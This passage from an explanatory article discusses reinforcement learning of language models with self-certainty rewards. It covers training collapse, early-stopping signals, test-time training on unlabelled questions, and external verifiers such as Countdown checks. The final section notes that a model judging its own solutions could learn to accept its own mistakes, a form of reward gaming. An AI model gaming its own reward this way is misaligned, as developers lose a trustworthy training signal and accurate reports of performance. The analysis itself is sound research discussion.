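Where some answers are available, a verifier can supply information about correctness that confidence lacks. But averaging the advantages from self-certainty and a verifier doesn't guarantee that correct responses get the highest average. In the earlier example of four responses, only the first was right. Its advantages were −1.18 from self-certainty and 1.73 from the verifier, which average to 0.28. The most confident wrong response had 1.57 and −0.58, which average to 0.50, so the update would still favour it most. If every response is wrong,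 the verifier's advantages are all zero and the update depends only on self-certainty.

This may be why Zhao and colleagues found that averaging the advantages worked no better than the verifier alone on Qwen2.5-3B. Using Intuitor only as a warm-up before switching to the verifier gave a better result on MATH500. The switch also ends self-certainty training before the point where longer runs collapsed. Neither experiment ran long enough to show whether a verifier prevents collapse while self-certainty remains part of the reward.

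### Stopping without an answer key

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Across the four Intuitor runs by Joarder and colleagues, GSM8K accuracy was highest after 20 or 40 updates, so a fixed limit in that range would have kept most of the gains. But the best stopping point varies. In *No Free Lunch*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was still improving after 80 updates, and changes to the batch size or learning rate could change when performance peaks.

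A warning sign computed from the model's own probabilities would adapt to each run, but its threshold may not transfer between models. The SIF researchers tried blocking updates when token entropy fell below 0.08. They chose that value by seeing where accuracy began to decline in a preliminary run, which requires answers to check against. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, entropy was 0.072 after 20 updates, before accuracy fell to zero, so the same threshold would have blocked updates too early. A limit on self-certainty has the same problem, because the usual level of self-certainty differs so much between models.

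Surface features of the responses may be more useful. A program can detect when responses stop containing readable answers, as happened in Joarder and colleagues' 1.5B run, without knowing the correct answers. It can also detect a sudden change in response length or a rise in the share of responses that reach the token limit. These checks would miss a model that confidently gives wrong answers in the right format.

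A small set of problems with known answers would be more reliable. With 100 problems, an accuracy of 73% has a standard error of about 4 points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not to find the exact peak. This greatly reduces the need for answers but doesn't remove it. It also works only if the test problems resemble the training problems.

### Training on the questions at hand

He et al. recommend internal rewards for test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. Their reason is that training on small datasets remained stable with a majority-vote reward. The model also only has to improve on those questions, and training can end after a few dozen updates.

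The researchers used SIF to train two 1.5B models for 80 updates on each of seven benchmarks and sampled eight responses per question. The average accuracy of single responses rose by 13.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 6.3 points for a distilled DeepSeek model. The share of questions with at least one correct response in eight rose by 4.8 and 3.9 points, respectively. These smaller gains suggest SIF did more than favour answers the models could already sample easily, though better formatting could also have produced them.

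Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, rose from 12.1% to 17.3% after 30 updates, then fell to 15.5% after 80. In the shorter comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, SIF ended at 80.3% on MATH500 and Intuitor at 75.3%. A developer using test-time training can also keep the original model and discard the adapted copy afterwards, which limits the damage if training goes wrong.

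### Checking answers outside the model

He et al. argue that rewards for long training runs should come from something other than the model's confidence. They point to tasks where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. In Countdown puzzles, for example, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 4 and 25 and a target of 103, finding $25 \times 4 + 3$ takes some search, but checking it takes only simple arithmetic. A program can also test a proposed integral by evaluating it at several points, and a proof assistant can check a formal proof.

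As an example of this approach, they studied self-verification and report what they call preliminary evidence that accuracy kept improving without the collapse they saw under internal rewards. The implications depend on what performs the check. If a program checks the arithmetic against the target, it is an ordinary verifier, and nobody has to write out a solution for each puzzle. If the model judges its own solution, the reward again depends on the weights being trained, and the model could learn to accept its own mistakes.

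An outside check removes the need for human answers only for tasks with an easy, reliable way to check the output. This excludes essays and most open-ended questions.
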